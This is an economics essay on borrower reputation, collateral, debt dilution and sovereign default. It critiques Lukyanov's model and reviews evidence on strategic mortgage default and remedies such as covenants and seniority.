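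The lender and the borrower together always end up with the whole asset, and a competitive lender pays the full average value of his share. The borrower values his own share at only 90% of its average, because he has to wait for it. He therefore does best to keep no share, by promising 200 and then defaulting whatever the price. The lender advances 100 for that promise, so the loan amounts to a sale of the asset.

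### What a price fall reveals

When the borrower's reputation is 0.85, both types still make the same choice at date 0. If only strategic borrowers pledged the asset, lenders would recognise them and lend no more than the asset's sale price.

Lukyanov shows that at date 1, an honest borrower who has repaid always prefers to sell the asset, and a strategic one copies him. Repaying the debt R1 therefore brings a strategic borrower the asset's price p1 and a new loan b1. He repays if p1 + b1 is greater than R1, or equivalently, if the new loan is greater than R1 − p1, the part of the debt that the asset doesn't cover. In the model without collateral, he compared the new loan with the whole debt.

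The best secured loan for the honest borrower gives him about 181 at date 0, and he owes about 193 in return. The table shows what happens at date 1.

| Price at date 1 | Range in general | Chance that a strategic borrower defaults | Reputation after repayment | New loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 93 | Below R1 − y | 100% | 1 | 100, owing 100 |
| 93 to 103 | R1 − y to R1 − βy | Falls from 100% to 37% | Falls from 1 to 0.9 | Equal to the shortfall, owing 100 |
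| 103 to 193 | R1 − βy to R1 | 37% | 0.9 | 90, owing 100, if a lender accepts |
| Above 193 | Above R1 | 0 | 0.85 | None |

If the price falls to 50, a strategic borrower who repaid 193 would recover an asset worth 50 and could borrow at most 100. He would lose 43, so he defaults. An honest borrower repays, so lenders can be sure of his type. If the price rises to 195, both types gain by repaying and selling, so lenders learn nothing from repayment. The borrower's reputation stays below β, and he doesn't want another loan.

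In the third range strategic borrowers have to randomise, as they did in the lending game with fixed terms, but here lenders must randomise too. At a price of 148 the shortfall is 45. In Lukyanov's equilibrium, strategic borrowers default just often enough for repayment to raise the reputation to 0.9, where an honest borrower is willing to borrow 90 against 100. But 90 is twice the shortfall, and a strategic borrower would repay for certain if he could count on getting it. Lenders therefore ration credit, accepting only half of these requests. In general they accept with probability

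(R1 − p1) / (β × y).

Lenders need to ration here only because the borrower asks for the largest loan he can repay. A loan of 45 against 50 would also leave both types indifferent, and lenders could then accept every request.

### The claim that they are complements

Lukyanov intends his main result, Theorem 4.3, to show that collateral and reputation are complements. One might expect them to be substitutes, since a borrower with good security has less need of a good reputation. According to his Proposition 3.3, a borrower with no asset and a reputation below β gets no credit. A borrower who has an asset but no reputation does best to sell it. By Theorem 4.3, a borrower with both may prefer to keep the asset and borrow against it.

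It gives a minimum reputation for this. Write k for the asset's price relative to income, p0 / y. The minimum is the larger of

1 − (1 − β) × (k + β/2)

and

[4 × (1 − β) × k × (k − 2) + A] / (5 − β), where A = β × (3 + β²) − 4 × (1 + β²).

The theorem says that this minimum is below β when k is neither too small nor too large. For β = 0.9, the stated limits on k are 0.55 and 5.44. Lukyanov explains that when the asset is cheap, the lender recovers little after a default and charges the honest borrower too much. When the asset is expensive, strategic borrowers usually repay, so repayment is weak evidence of honesty.

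The sign of A in the second expression is wrong, because Lukyanov's formula for the honest borrower's payoff implies that A should be subtracted. The error matters for expensive assets. If the asset is worth 300 and the reputation is 0.89, the borrower should pledge under the theorem, which requires a reputation of at least 0.655. But the payoff formula gives 459.65 for pledging and 471 for selling. With the sign corrected, the upper limit on k is 1 + ½ × √(β × (4 − β)), or about 1.84.

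At a price of 100, the theorem is too strict instead. It puts the minimum reputation at 0.855, but on Lukyanov's own comparison, pledging already beats selling at a reputation of about 0.83. The first expression marks the point where the honest borrower's debt reaches the most he can be sure of repaying, which is a different threshold.

### What the borrower could do after selling

The sign error changes the range of the theorem, but the comparison behind the theorem has a more serious fault. Lukyanov assumes that a borrower who sells the asset then gets no credit, as Proposition 3.3 implies. But that proposition omits the risky unsecured loan, which a borrower with a reputation of 0.85 would still want after a sale.

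| Choice at date 0 | Honest borrower's payoff |
|---|---|
| Sell the asset and never borrow | 271 |
| Pledge the asset and owe about 193 | 272.87 |
| Sell the asset and take the risky unsecured loan | Up to 275 |

Pledging is better than selling and giving up on credit, but worse than selling and borrowing on reputation alone. A strategic borrower also prefers the last option, which gives him at least 356, compared with about 352 from pledging.

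Collateral appears to help because Lukyanov treats secured and unsecured loans inconsistently. A borrower who repays a secured loan after a price fall proves his honesty and can then borrow 100 at par, but Proposition 3.3 omits this later loan when the first loan was unsecured.

### Why pledging never does better

When the date-1 price is below the debt, the lender receives the asset's value whether or not the borrower defaults, either by seizing the asset or by getting the money from its sale. Pledging is therefore like selling the asset and also taking an unsecured loan, on which the borrower owes the shortfall. But the borrower can't choose the size of this loan, because it depends on the price.

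The table applies this to the debt of 193. Since the asset's average price at date 1 equals its price at date 0, the honest borrower's gain over selling and never borrowing can be calculated separately for each price.

| Price at date 1 | Shortfall | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 173 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 133 | 2.35 |
| 98 | 95 | 4 |
| 148 | 45 | 2 |
| 198 | None, with 5 left over | −0.5 |

The gain is at most 4 and averages 1.87 over all possible prices. For any debt and any reputation π0 between β² and β, the gain depends on the shortfall D as follows.

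- If D is greater than y, the gain is β × (1 − β) × y − (β − π0) × D. This falls as D rises, and at D = y it equals (π0 − β²) × y.
- If D is between βy and y, the gain is exactly (π0 − β²) × y.
- If D is between 0 and βy, the gain is (π0 − β²) × D / β, which is no more than (π0 − β²) × y.
- If the asset is worth more than the debt, the borrower loses (1 − β) times the difference, because he could have had that money at date 0.

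So at every price, pledging the asset gains the borrower at most (π0 − β²) × y, while selling it and taking the risky unsecured loan gains him that amount, or as close to it as he likes. When his reputation is below β², neither option gives him a positive gain, so collateral doesn't bring credit to any borrower whom unsecured lenders would have to turn away.

Lukyanov describes reputation as a kind of insurance against falls in the asset's price. In these figures, pledging seems to do worse because the price can change. If the price were certain to stay at 100, the borrower could receive 185 against a debt of 200, leaving a shortfall of exactly 100. If strategic borrowers default when indifferent, his payoff would be 275, the same as from selling and borrowing unsecured.

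### When an owner would rather keep the asset

The theorem's conclusion would hold if something, such as a law requiring security for first loans, prevented unsecured borrowing at date 0. The borrower would then choose between 271 from selling the asset and 272.87 from pledging it, and he would need both the asset and the reputation to get the extra 1.87.

A more natural reason is that the asset may be worth more to its owner than to anyone else, as a home often is. Lukyanov considers an asset that brings its owner an income x at each date. A lender can't seize this income, but the owner loses it if he defaults. Even a borrower known to be strategic may then keep the asset. With x = 10, he sells only if the price is at least 2x / (1 − β²), or about 105. Below that price he takes a loan of 20, which he always repays to keep the income.

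Lukyanov doesn't combine this income with a reputation, but a simple case shows how the two could work together. Suppose the asset brings in 10 at date 1 only, and only if the borrower has repaid. A strategic borrower now has 10 more to lose by defaulting, so the debt can rise from 193 to 203 without making him default more often. The lender advances about 190, and an honest borrower with a reputation of 0.85 gets about 281.9. He would still get at most 275 by selling the asset and borrowing unsecured.

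Here collateral and reputation are complements. If lenders were certain that an honest borrower was strategic, he could get only about 271.3 by pledging the asset. His reputation therefore adds more than 10 to his payoff if he keeps the asset, but at most 4 if he sells it.

Another possibility is that good borrowers have income that lenders cannot observe, as in *Leverage Dynamics and Credit Quality* (Ordoñez, Perez-Reyna and Yogo, 2019). They reveal this income by borrowing a large amount and repaying it. Repayment then shows that a borrower was able to pay, whereas in Lukyanov's model everyone already knows this, so repayment shows only that he was willing.

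### Did homeowners walk away from their mortgages?

Lukyanov has mortgages in mind. After American house prices began to fall in 2007, millions of borrowers owed more than their homes were worth. His model predicts that strategic borrowers in this position would default even though they could pay. He cites an estimate that about 30% of housing delinquencies were strategic, which suggests that many did.

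Other research from the time produced similar figures. In *The Determinants of Attitudes towards Strategic Default on Mortgages*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011) asked a representative sample of American households how many defaulters they knew and how many of those could have afforded to pay. The answers implied that 26.4% of defaults were strategic in March 2009 and 35.1% in September 2010. The 31% reported in National Mortgage News' *Strategic Defaults Comprised 31% of Q1 Foreclosures* comes from the same survey, so it isn't independent support.

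This method depends on people knowing their acquaintances' finances, but someone may know that a neighbour still has a job without knowing about his medical bills. Asking defaulters themselves has the opposite problem, since a strategic defaulter has good reason to claim hardship.

Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, avoided both problems. They linked the mortgage records of 3.2 million borrowers to their Chase bank accounts and examined 52,519 defaults by underwater borrowers and 86,693 by borrowers whose homes were worth more than they owed. They counted a borrower as in default after three missed payments. An owner with positive equity has nothing to gain by walking away, so Ganong and Noel assumed that misfortune caused each of those defaults. They could then use the fall in these owners' incomes as a benchmark for defaults caused by misfortune.

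In the year before default, the monthly income of owners with positive equity fell by an average of 92.8% of a mortgage payment. For underwater defaulters, the fall was 87.1%. Among underwater borrowers in general, including those who kept paying, it was only 0.9%. If every underwater default had been strategic, the defaulters' incomes should have looked like those of underwater borrowers in general. The share of underwater defaults that required a misfortune is therefore

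(87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) = 94%.

The remaining 6% were strategic. Ganong and Noel then used regional differences in house prices to estimate the effect of negative equity itself on defaults. They concluded that misfortune alone caused 70% of underwater defaults, and that another 24% required both misfortune and negative equity.

Ganong and Noel also explain why earlier estimates of strategic default, which ranged from 30% to 70%, were so high. Earlier researchers had treated a default as strategic if they could find no sign of hardship, but their data missed many kinds of hardship. Ganong and Noel avoided this bias by averaging over a comparison group with the same gaps in its data. They also found little strategic default when they applied their method to an older public survey, so the result doesn't depend on the bank's customers.

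Low (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *What Triggers Mortgage Default?*, using a survey linked to a national mortgage database. Nearly all defaulters reported at least one shock to their finances, and about a third of defaults came from shocks other than a loss of income, such as illness or unexpected expenses. Low's data cover defaults from about 2014 to 2018, when fewer people were underwater than in the crisis, so they alone can't show how common strategic default was then.

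The 6% figure is much better evidence than the 30% one, but it measures how many defaults were strategic, not how many borrowers were strategic. A strategic borrower in Lukyanov's sense repays whenever that is better for him, and walking away from a house may be worse for him than the house's price suggests. To match how rarely underwater borrowers defaulted, Ganong and Noel had to assume in one model that defaulting was as painful as losing 25% of lifetime consumption. That could reflect widespread honesty, and Guiso and colleagues found that 82% of people thought strategic default immoral.

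Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues (2025), in *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?*, suggest that many underwater homeowners kept paying because it was the better deal financially. A family that gives up its house has to rent another, and rents stayed fairly flat while house prices collapsed. Once their model accounts for this, a default penalty of 0.7% of lifetime consumption is enough to explain the data. They calculate that a permanent 10% fall in rents would raise default rates by up to 5 percentage points, with the largest effects among the most indebted households.

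This weakens the signal at the centre of Lukyanov's argument. If a strategic homeowner would also have kept paying after the price fell, his repayment doesn't distinguish him from an honest one. And if nearly all defaults follow a financial shock, a borrower who keeps paying through a housing crash has mainly shown that he didn't suffer a financial shock.

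## What happens when the borrower can take further loans before repaying?

In Lukyanov's model the borrower settles each loan before taking the next, but many borrowers don't. A household may open a second credit card while it still owes money on the first, and a government may sell new bonds every few months. The old and new lenders then have claims on the same income, and the old lender can lose even if everyone knows the borrower's type.

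Suppose a borrower will earn either 100 or 200 next year, with equal chance, and lenders charge only for default risk. He promises 100 to a first lender, who expects full repayment because the borrower will earn at least that much, and so lends 100. The borrower then promises another 100 to a second lender. If he can't pay both in full, they share his income equally. Each lender now gets 100 in a good year and 50 in a bad one, so each promise is worth 75, and the second lender lends that amount. The borrower's expected repayments rise from 100 to 150, so he receives 75 for an expected extra payment of 50. The difference comes from the first lender, whose claim loses 25 of its value through what economists call debt dilution.

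A first lender who foresees the second loan will lend only 75. If he also foresees a third promise of 100, he will lend only 50. By that stage the borrower has pledged everything he could earn, so he loses nothing by making another promise.

When lenders foresee dilution, the borrower bears its cost. In this example the cost is zero, because he raises 150 against repayments that average 150. But suppose each default destroys 20 of his income through legal fees or lost business. With two loans, each promise is now worth 70, so he raises 140 and keeps nothing next year. If he could commit to a single loan, he would raise 100 and keep an average of 50, for a total of 150. Because he can't commit, the first lender expects a second loan and pays him only 70. If he stopped there, he would have 120 in total, the 70 plus an average of 50 next year. A second loan raises his total to 140, so he takes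 it.

### Borrowing from one bank after another

Giving the first lender priority seems to solve the problem. If default costs nothing and the borrower must repay the first lender in full before the second gets anything, the first promise is again worth 100. The second promise is worth 50, which is what it costs the borrower.

Bizer and DeMarzo (1992), in *Sequential Banking*, showed that priority is not enough to protect an earlier lender if the borrower's own conduct affects his chance of repaying. For example, suppose a project pays 100 with a 90% chance if the borrower works hard and a 60% chance if he doesn't, and otherwise pays nothing. Hard work costs him the equivalent of 10. He owes a first bank 60, so he keeps 40 if the project succeeds. Working hard raises his expected payoff by 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is more than 10, so he does it. The bank's claim is therefore worth 0.9 × 60 =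 54.

A second bank now lends to the borrower in return for a promise of 40, to be repaid after the first bank. He would then keep nothing even if the project succeeded, so he stops working hard. The second bank expects this and lends 0.6 × 40 = 24. The value of the first bank's claim falls from 54 to 36, even though it is still repaid first. A patient borrower would refuse the second loan, because he would receive 24 and give up an expected 26, net of effort. But if he values next year's money at only 80% of today's, that 26 is worth 20.8 to him, and he accepts.

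Bizer and DeMarzo conclude that interest rates are higher than they would be if borrowers could commit to one bank. Borrowers nevertheless end up with more debt and default more often. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2018), in *The Leverage Ratchet Effect*, find that shareholders face a similar temptation once their company has debt. They resist reducing it, and they would add more even if the new debt ranked below the old and lowered the value of the whole firm.

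A later loan can help or hurt earlier lenders, depending on the borrower. De Giorgi, Drenik and Seira (2023) combined credit card applications to a large bank with data on all the applicants' other loans. An additional credit line raised default on previous loans by 19 percentage points for applicants with low credit scores and lowered it by 5.9 points for those with high scores. The high scorers used the new credit to smooth their payments on old loans, while the low scorers increased their total debt.

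### Why a better project may attract less money

Green and Liu (2021), in *A dynamic theory of multiple borrowing*, work out how much damage borrowing from a series of lenders can do. An entrepreneur visits lenders one at a time to finance a project. Each lender sees all the loans the entrepreneur has already taken, and after each loan he has some chance of meeting another lender before he has to invest. Later he learns how much a default would cost him, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and he repays only if that cost exceeds his total debt. He therefore has a 70% chance of repaying a total debt of 30.

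Suppose each unit the borrower invests returns 2. If he can meet only one lender, he does best to promise 33.3 and receive 22.2. Now suppose he unexpectedly meets a second lender and offers to owe 1 more. This lender will pay about 0.67 for the promise, the chance that it is repaid. The first lender would have paid only 0.33, because the extra debt also makes the existing 33.3 one percentage point less likely to be repaid, a loss the second lender doesn't bear.

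All lenders anticipate this and charge more from the start. Green and Liu's formulas give the following averages.

| Chance of meeting another lender | Debt | Investment | Entrepreneur's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 38.2 | 20.6 | 11.8 |
| 90% | 46.1 | 18.0 | 3.9 |

As the chance approaches 100%, the gain falls to zero. The entrepreneur still borrows and invests, but the cost of default uses up everything he earns from the project.

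The problem is worse for better projects, because their owners have more reason to keep borrowing. If each unit returned 4 instead of 2, an entrepreneur with one lender would invest 24.5 instead of 22.2. With a 90% chance of meeting another lender, he would invest only 15.5, compared with 18.0 if each unit returned 2.

Pledgeability, the share of an investment that lenders can recover after a default, has a mixed effect. If lenders can recover half, each unit of risky lending supports two units of investment, which makes the first loan more useful but also makes every later loan more tempting. Investment rises from 22.2 to 48 with one lender, but only from 18.0 to 33.2 with a 90% chance of another. The entrepreneur is better off in both cases, but his inability to commit now reduces investment by about 15 instead of about 4.

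Poor prospects for expansion can help the entrepreneur for the same reason. For example, a project that returns 1.8 per unit on the first 20 units and nothing on further units is worse than the original project at every scale. But after raising 20, he has no use for another loan, and the first lender knows this. If he has a 90% chance of meeting further lenders, he gains 12.2 from this project and 3.9 from the better one. Green and Liu prove that an entrepreneur may deliberately choose the worse project for this reason.

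Green and Liu connect their theory to the microfinance crisis in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. According to survey estimates from 2009, 84% of villagers there had loans from more than one lender, and the median household had four. Widespread default followed in 2010. This pattern fits their theory, but they acknowledge that inexperience and a rush for market share could also explain it. They also cite a study in Bangladesh in which households with overlapping loans were better off and did not have excessive debt.

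### Companies that can always issue more debt

*Leverage Dynamics without Commitment* (DeMarzo and He, 2017) studies the extreme case in which a company can issue or buy back debt at any moment, at no cost. Debt benefits shareholders because interest payments reduce the company's taxes, but too much debt leads to bankruptcy, which is costly.

If a bond sold for more than it would cost shareholders to service, they would issue another one immediately. Nothing would stop them from continuing, and investors who expect this offer less. The price therefore settles where one more bond brings in exactly what it costs:

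p = −∂V/∂F,

where p is the bond's price, V is the value of the shares and F is the total amount of debt. The right-hand side is the fall in the shares' value when debt rises by one unit.

Since shareholders gain nothing from any bond they issue, their shares are worth the same as if the company had committed never to issue debt again. The company does issue more debt and collects the tax benefits, but earlier and more frequent bankruptcy cancels them out. DeMarzo and He compare the company to a monopolist selling a durable good, who earns no monopoly profit if buyers know he will keep cutting his price.

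Bond prices also reflect debt that the company has not yet issued. In one version of the model, the lack of commitment lowers the price of a bond by the fraction

tax rate × coupon / (coupon + share of debt repaid each year).

With a tax rate of 35%, a coupon of 8% and a tenth of the debt repaid each year, the bond sells for about 16% less than it would if the company could commit to issuing no more debt. This discount is the same no matter how safe the company is now.

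In the main version, creditors recover nothing from a bankrupt company, so new creditors can't take a share of what old ones would have received. New debt harms the old creditors only by making default come sooner. If creditors recover something and all rank equally, shareholders issue unlimited debt at the moment of default, which leaves the old creditors with nothing.

This loss is much larger than in Lukyanov's unsecured model, where a risky first loan gave the honest borrower almost the same payoff as a binding promise. The exact result depends on free and continuous borrowing, whereas real companies face delays and fees. DeMarzo (2019), in *Collateral and Commitment*, points out that the opposite assumption also fits the facts badly. A company with complete power to commit would finance itself almost entirely with debt, and would avoid default by promising to sell shares and pay down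 the debt whenever business declined. Companies don't behave like this, so their power to commit is presumably partial.

### How much sovereign default comes from dilution?

A government can't control what its successors borrow, so buyers of its long-term bonds have to allow for later governments' borrowing. In *Debt Dilution and Sovereign Default Risk*, Hatchondo, Martinez and Sosa-Padilla (2016) estimated the effect with a model fitted to Spain's debt and interest rates from 2008 to 2013. They then changed one rule, requiring the government to compensate existing bondholders whenever new borrowing lowered the price of their bonds.

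| Simulated average | With dilution | Without dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of annual income | 61.8% | 58.6% |
| Average duration of debt | 5.95 years | 7.70 years |
| Extra interest on long-term debt | 2.10 points | 0.60 points |
| Defaults per 100 years | 2.78 | 0.61 |

On these figures, dilution accounts for 78% of defaults. Average debt falls only slightly when dilution stops, so lower debt can't fully explain the drop in defaults. Any given amount of debt also becomes safer, because investors no longer expect the government to add so much to it. The government borrows less in bad years, when new debt would lower bond prices the most. This makes consumption more volatile, but Hatchondo and colleagues find that the benefit of fewer defaults outweighs the added volatility.

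The 78% figure comes from simulations, since Spain did not default in the period studied. The share is fairly stable under other assumptions, including those of an earlier version fitted to Argentina, and ranges from 77% to 86%. All these estimates come from the same family of models, so they don't test whether the models describe governments correctly.

### Would the remedies still work when lenders need them?

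A borrower who dilutes an old loan harms the first lender, whereas no lender loses if Lukyanov's borrower breaks his promise to take a particular second loan. In the opening example, the borrower gains 25 and the lender loses 25, so the borrower can't profit by paying for the lender's consent. If default destroys 20 of the borrower's income, he gains 20 and the lender loses 30. The lender therefore has good reason to object, but also needs the power to act.

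Lenders to companies often get this power from covenants, clauses that restrict what a borrower may do before repaying. Some covenants limit total debt, and others raise the interest rate on the existing loan if the company borrows more. Green and Liu propose a tax with a similar effect, in which each new lender pays earlier lenders for the damage to their claims. In the opening example, the second lender would pay 25 to the first and have only 50 left for the borrower, who would no longer gain from the loan. A regulator could calculate the tax from the loan terms, but to set the right ceiling on debt or interest rates, he would also need to know how productive each borrower was. India imposed both kinds of ceiling on microfinance in 2011.

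A covenant works only if the lender can enforce it in time. A promise not to pledge assets to anyone else, for example, generally binds the borrower but not a new lender who takes them as security, so the borrower may have nothing left to seize by the time the first lender sues. Companies may also neglect protection until it is too late. In the model in *The Private and Social Value of Capital Structure Commitment* (2019), they use more unprotected debt in good times, while the cost of being unable to commit rises in bad times.

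For governments, Hatchondo and colleagues rely on cross-default clauses, under which missing one payment counts as a default on all the debt. A government that wants to avoid default will then make the payments its covenants require. One that has already decided to default has no reason to comply, so the covenant has to restrain borrowing well before that point. Their ideal covenant also requires knowing what the bond price would have been without the new loan. A simpler covenant that penalizes debt above half of annual income doesn't require this, but it gives up some of the benefit.

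Seniority depends on someone dividing the borrower's assets in the promised order. Bankruptcy courts can do this for firms and households. In the model of Bisin and Rampini (2006), bankruptcy lets a main bank claim everything the borrower owns above a protected minimum, even though the bank can't stop the borrower from taking loans elsewhere. Governments usually end a default by offering creditors new bonds, and the offer fails unless enough creditors accept. Junior creditors can therefore hold out for better treatment, which weakens seniority just when it is supposed to apply. Even perfect seniority would not solve the problem Bizer and DeMarzo identified, because the borrower would still work less hard after taking further loans.

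Short loans need less enforcement because a lender whose loan is due next month has little time to suffer from dilution and can refuse to renew if the borrower has taken on too much debt. In exchange, the borrower has to refinance often, perhaps when credit is expensive. In the Spanish simulations, the government lengthened its debt by almost two years once dilution was no longer a concern. DeMarzo and He are less optimistic about short loans. In their model, shareholders issue short-term debt more aggressively because they know it will soon fall due, so the debt can shrink if business declines. The extra default costs again cancel the tax gains, even as loan length approaches zero.

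An exclusive lender would account for the damage a new loan does to his earlier one. In the opening example, he would pay only 50 for the second promise because it raises the total value of his promises from 100 to 150. But it is hard to keep the borrower exclusive when a rival will pay 75. Exclusivity can also leave a good project short of money if each lender has little to lend. Green and Liu find that having more lenders can help in that case, despite the extra dilution.

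Collateral is easier to defend, because a lender with a registered claim on an asset keeps that claim whatever the borrower does later. DeMarzo describes collateral as a low-cost way to commit. But if secured lenders always have priority, unsecured lenders have more to fear from them. Donaldson, Gromb and Piacentino (2019), in *The Paradox of Pledgeability*, show how this can lead creditors to demand collateral to protect themselves from one another. The borrower then has fewer unpledged assets to finance later investments.

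A credit registry, which records a borrower's existing loans, does little by itself to prevent dilution. Lenders in Green and Liu's model already see every earlier loan, and dilution still happens. The second lender can take the first loan into account when setting his terms, but the first lender cannot see a loan that has not yet been made. A registry becomes useful when a covenant, a debt ceiling or the borrower's reputation attaches consequences to the loans it records. More transparency may also have drawbacks. Axelson and Makarov (2026), in *Sequential credit markets*, study investors with private information about the projects they finance. These investors earn excessive profits however many of them compete. Reducing transparency restores competition, though it may make the market less efficient.

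### When dilution prevents a failure

All these remedies make new borrowing harder, which hurts a borrower who needs money in an emergency. Donaldson, Piacentino and Yu (2026) argue in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks Revisited* that dilution can make a banking system safer.

Suppose two banks each have an asset worth 100 if they hold it to the end, but outside lenders can recover only 40 of that. Each bank also owes 50 to the other, due at the end. One of them suddenly needs 60. It can offer new lenders the 40 from its asset and the 50 the other bank owes it, so it borrows 60 and gives the new lenders priority. After it repays them, 30 is left for the other bank, which it owes 50. The healthy bank pays 50 and receives 30, so it has in effect contributed 20 to a rescue, without any negotiation or order from a regulator.

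If the banks had cancelled their equal debts beforehand, the troubled bank could have raised only 40. It would have failed, and the 60 that outsiders can't recover would have been lost. Regulators often encourage banks to cancel such debts to stop failures from spreading, but in this model doing so removes the insurance. The rescue works only if new lenders will still lend against good security during a crisis. If the debts between banks are too large, they can also keep a bank open that ought to close.

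## Is the threat to cut off a defaulter credible?

Covenants and seniority protect a lender only if the borrower has some reason to repay. In Lukyanov's model, that reason came from lenders' doubt about the borrower's type. An older theory, from Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), doesn't rely on hidden types. They argued that a country repays its foreign debts because defaulters lose access to credit, and it will need credit again when its income falls. Nobody knows which loan to a country will be the last, so lending doesn't unravel from the end.

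Suppose a country's income alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. At an interest rate of 5%, it borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in the next good one, so it consumes 100 in bad years and 99 in good ones. If it defaults, foreigners never deal with it again, and its consumption swings between 120 and 80. Defaulting in a good year saves the country 21 at once but leaves it 20 short in every later bad year. If its utility is the logarithm of its consumption, it repays if its discount factor is above about 0.86.

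The threat works here because it cuts the country off from all foreign finance, including savings accounts.

### Default, then save

In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) asked what happens if a defaulter can no longer borrow but can still save abroad. In the example, the country can default in a good year, keep the 21 it owes, and deposit 20 of it at 5%. It withdraws 21 in the next bad year, deposits 20 again in the following good year, and so on.

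| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 80 |
| Consumption if it borrows and repays | 99 | 100 |
| Consumption if it defaults and saves | 100 | 101 |

The country has 1 more to consume in every year, including the year of the default. It would therefore default no matter how patient it was or how much it disliked fluctuations.

The same plan works for more complicated debts:

1. Find the date at which the country's debt is highest, and call that debt D.
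2. Default at that date and keep the money.
3. From then on, hold savings equal to D minus whatever the country would have owed at each date if it had kept borrowing. Since D is the highest debt, this is never negative, so the country never needs a loan.
4. If the interest rate is r, the country can consume r × D / (1 + r) more at every date than if it had repaid.

With a debt of 21 and a rate of 5%, the gain is 1, as in the table. Lenders who foresee the default won't let the debt reach 21. But if they set a lower ceiling, the country will default when its debt reaches that ceiling, so the only sustainable ceiling is zero.

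Savings may run out if bad years come at random, so the general argument also uses insurance that the country pays for in advance. Suppose each year is equally likely to be good or bad. Lenders advance 20 every year and ask for 42 back if the next year is good and nothing if it is bad, for an average return of 5%. The country then consumes 98 in good years and 100 in bad ones. If it instead refuses to pay the 42 in a good year, and from then on spends 20 every year on a policy that pays 42 if the next year is bad, it consumes 100 in good years and 102 in bad ones.

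Bulow and Rogoff's companion paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, explains that an insurer would sell this policy because a defaulter who pays cash in advance is a safe customer. The banks holding the bad debts may be angry enough to refuse the country, but nobody else has a reason to. Earlier lenders could stop the plan if they could seize the country's deposits or insurance payments, but repayment would then depend on the courts rather than on reputation. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lending to small countries must rest on direct sanctions.

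Here too, the problem is that the country can't commit to future contracts, in this case the ones it would sign after a default. In a bad year with no savings, a loan of 20 would raise its consumption from 80 to 100, at a cost of 1 in every later year. Both the country and a lender would accept those terms if the country could commit never to open a foreign savings account after defaulting. It can't, so it gets no loan. Lukyanov's borrower had trouble because he might decline a later loan, not because he might become a saver.

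According to Grossman and Van Huyck's *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, defaults have usually come in bad times, have usually been partial, and haven't kept countries out of the credit market for long. This is hard to reconcile with permanent exclusion. But sanctions don't obviously explain lending either. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, cite evidence that lenders and their governments have been markedly reluctant to interfere with a defaulter's trade. They also note that lending to governments has been profitable on average, despite many defaults.

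### Who will look after a defaulter's savings?

Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter pays an insurer first and relies on it to pay later. Kletzer and Wright question whether the insurer would keep that promise. If no court can make a country pay a foreign bank, perhaps none can make the bank pay the country. Cole and Kehoe made a related point about bankers who are free to default on a government.

In Kletzer and Wright's model, a country with a fluctuating income trades with lenders indefinitely, and neither side can commit to future payments. Suppose the country defaults on Bank A and turns to Bank B for a loan. When B's loan comes due, A offers to resume business in return for a smaller payment than the country owes B. The country accepts and leaves B with nothing. B expects this, so it doesn't lend. If the country deposits money with B instead, B keeps it, because it has no future business with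 the country to protect. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheat the cheater".

The punishment doesn't need to last long. Bank A stops lending until the country makes a payment large enough to give A all the benefit of resuming business. The country is then no better off than under permanent exclusion, but lending may restart after a single period. Permanent exclusion would also be hard to sustain, because the bank and the country could both gain by agreeing to end it. Kletzer and Wright's punishment leaves no agreement that would benefit both, and it fits the record of quick returns to the market much better.

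The threat works only if the country values the future enough. Kletzer and Wright calculate that lending can smooth consumption at least partly if the discount factor is above 0.92, but that complete smoothing requires 0.96. They assume fairly strong risk aversion and income that varies by about 4%, the Latin American average in the 1980s.

Their reply depends on the country having no safe way to save. They assume that goods can't be stored, so the country can save only by giving them to someone who may not repay. In the alternating example, a country that could store 20 at home could consume 100 every year, even without interest, which is at least as good as repaying. Governments also routinely hold foreign bonds as reserves, so they evidently trust some foreign institutions to pay. The reply is more convincing for insurance against a run of bad years, because storage can't provide it and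 an insurer might find an excuse not to pay.

Cole and Kehoe (1998) argued that a default might damage a government's reputation outside the credit market, for example with trading partners or investors. In the example, the country gains 1 a year by defaulting, so it would repay if it would otherwise lose more than that in these other relationships, which savings can't replace. But if everyone already knows what the government wants, a trading partner learns nothing new from its default and has no reason to treat it as a warning. This reply therefore again depends on hidden types.

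### Low interest rates

The country's gain from defaulting, r × D / (1 + r), disappears when the interest rate is zero. The country then consumes 100 every year whether it borrows 20 and repays 20 or saves 20 and withdraws 20. At a negative interest rate, a saver loses money and a borrower gains, so the country would rather keep its access to credit.

Bulow and Rogoff took a positive world interest rate as given. Hellwig and Lorenzoni instead let the rate adjust in an economy where nobody can commit to repay, and found that it can fall far enough to make repayment worthwhile. In their simplest case, debts are self-enforcing if the interest rate is no higher than the economy's growth rate. A borrower can then roll over his debt indefinitely without it outgrowing his income, so in effect he never has to repay it out of his own resources.

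Lenders accept such debts much as people accept banknotes, because they expect someone else to take them later. Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove that self-enforcing private debt produces the same outcomes as government debt not backed by taxes, or as a bubble in an asset that pays nothing. Bulow and Rogoff had excluded this kind of borrowing by assuming that a borrower's whole future income has a finite value today, which limits what he can owe. That value is infinite when interest rates are at or below the growth rate.

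This answers the theorem for an economy as a whole, but it doesn't help a small country that faces a high world interest rate. Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis (2021), in *Sustainable debt*, add two criticisms. The amount of debt depends on what lenders happen to expect, since any amount that borrowers can roll over is sustainable. And rolling debt over forever requires the long-term interest rate to equal the growth rate exactly, which is unlikely when rates vary and people can't insure against every risk.

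Bloise and colleagues show that reputation can still support debt when interest rates move above and below the growth rate. In a simple version of their example, a borrower with a steady income always owes 10. In half of all years, a new promise to repay 10 the next year sells for 9.5, so he pays 0.5 to renew his debt. In the other half it sells for 11, so he receives 1. If he defaults in a year when he would have to pay, he saves 0.5 but gives up an average gain of 0.25 in each later year. With a discount factor of 0.8, those gains are worth about 1 to him today, so he repays.

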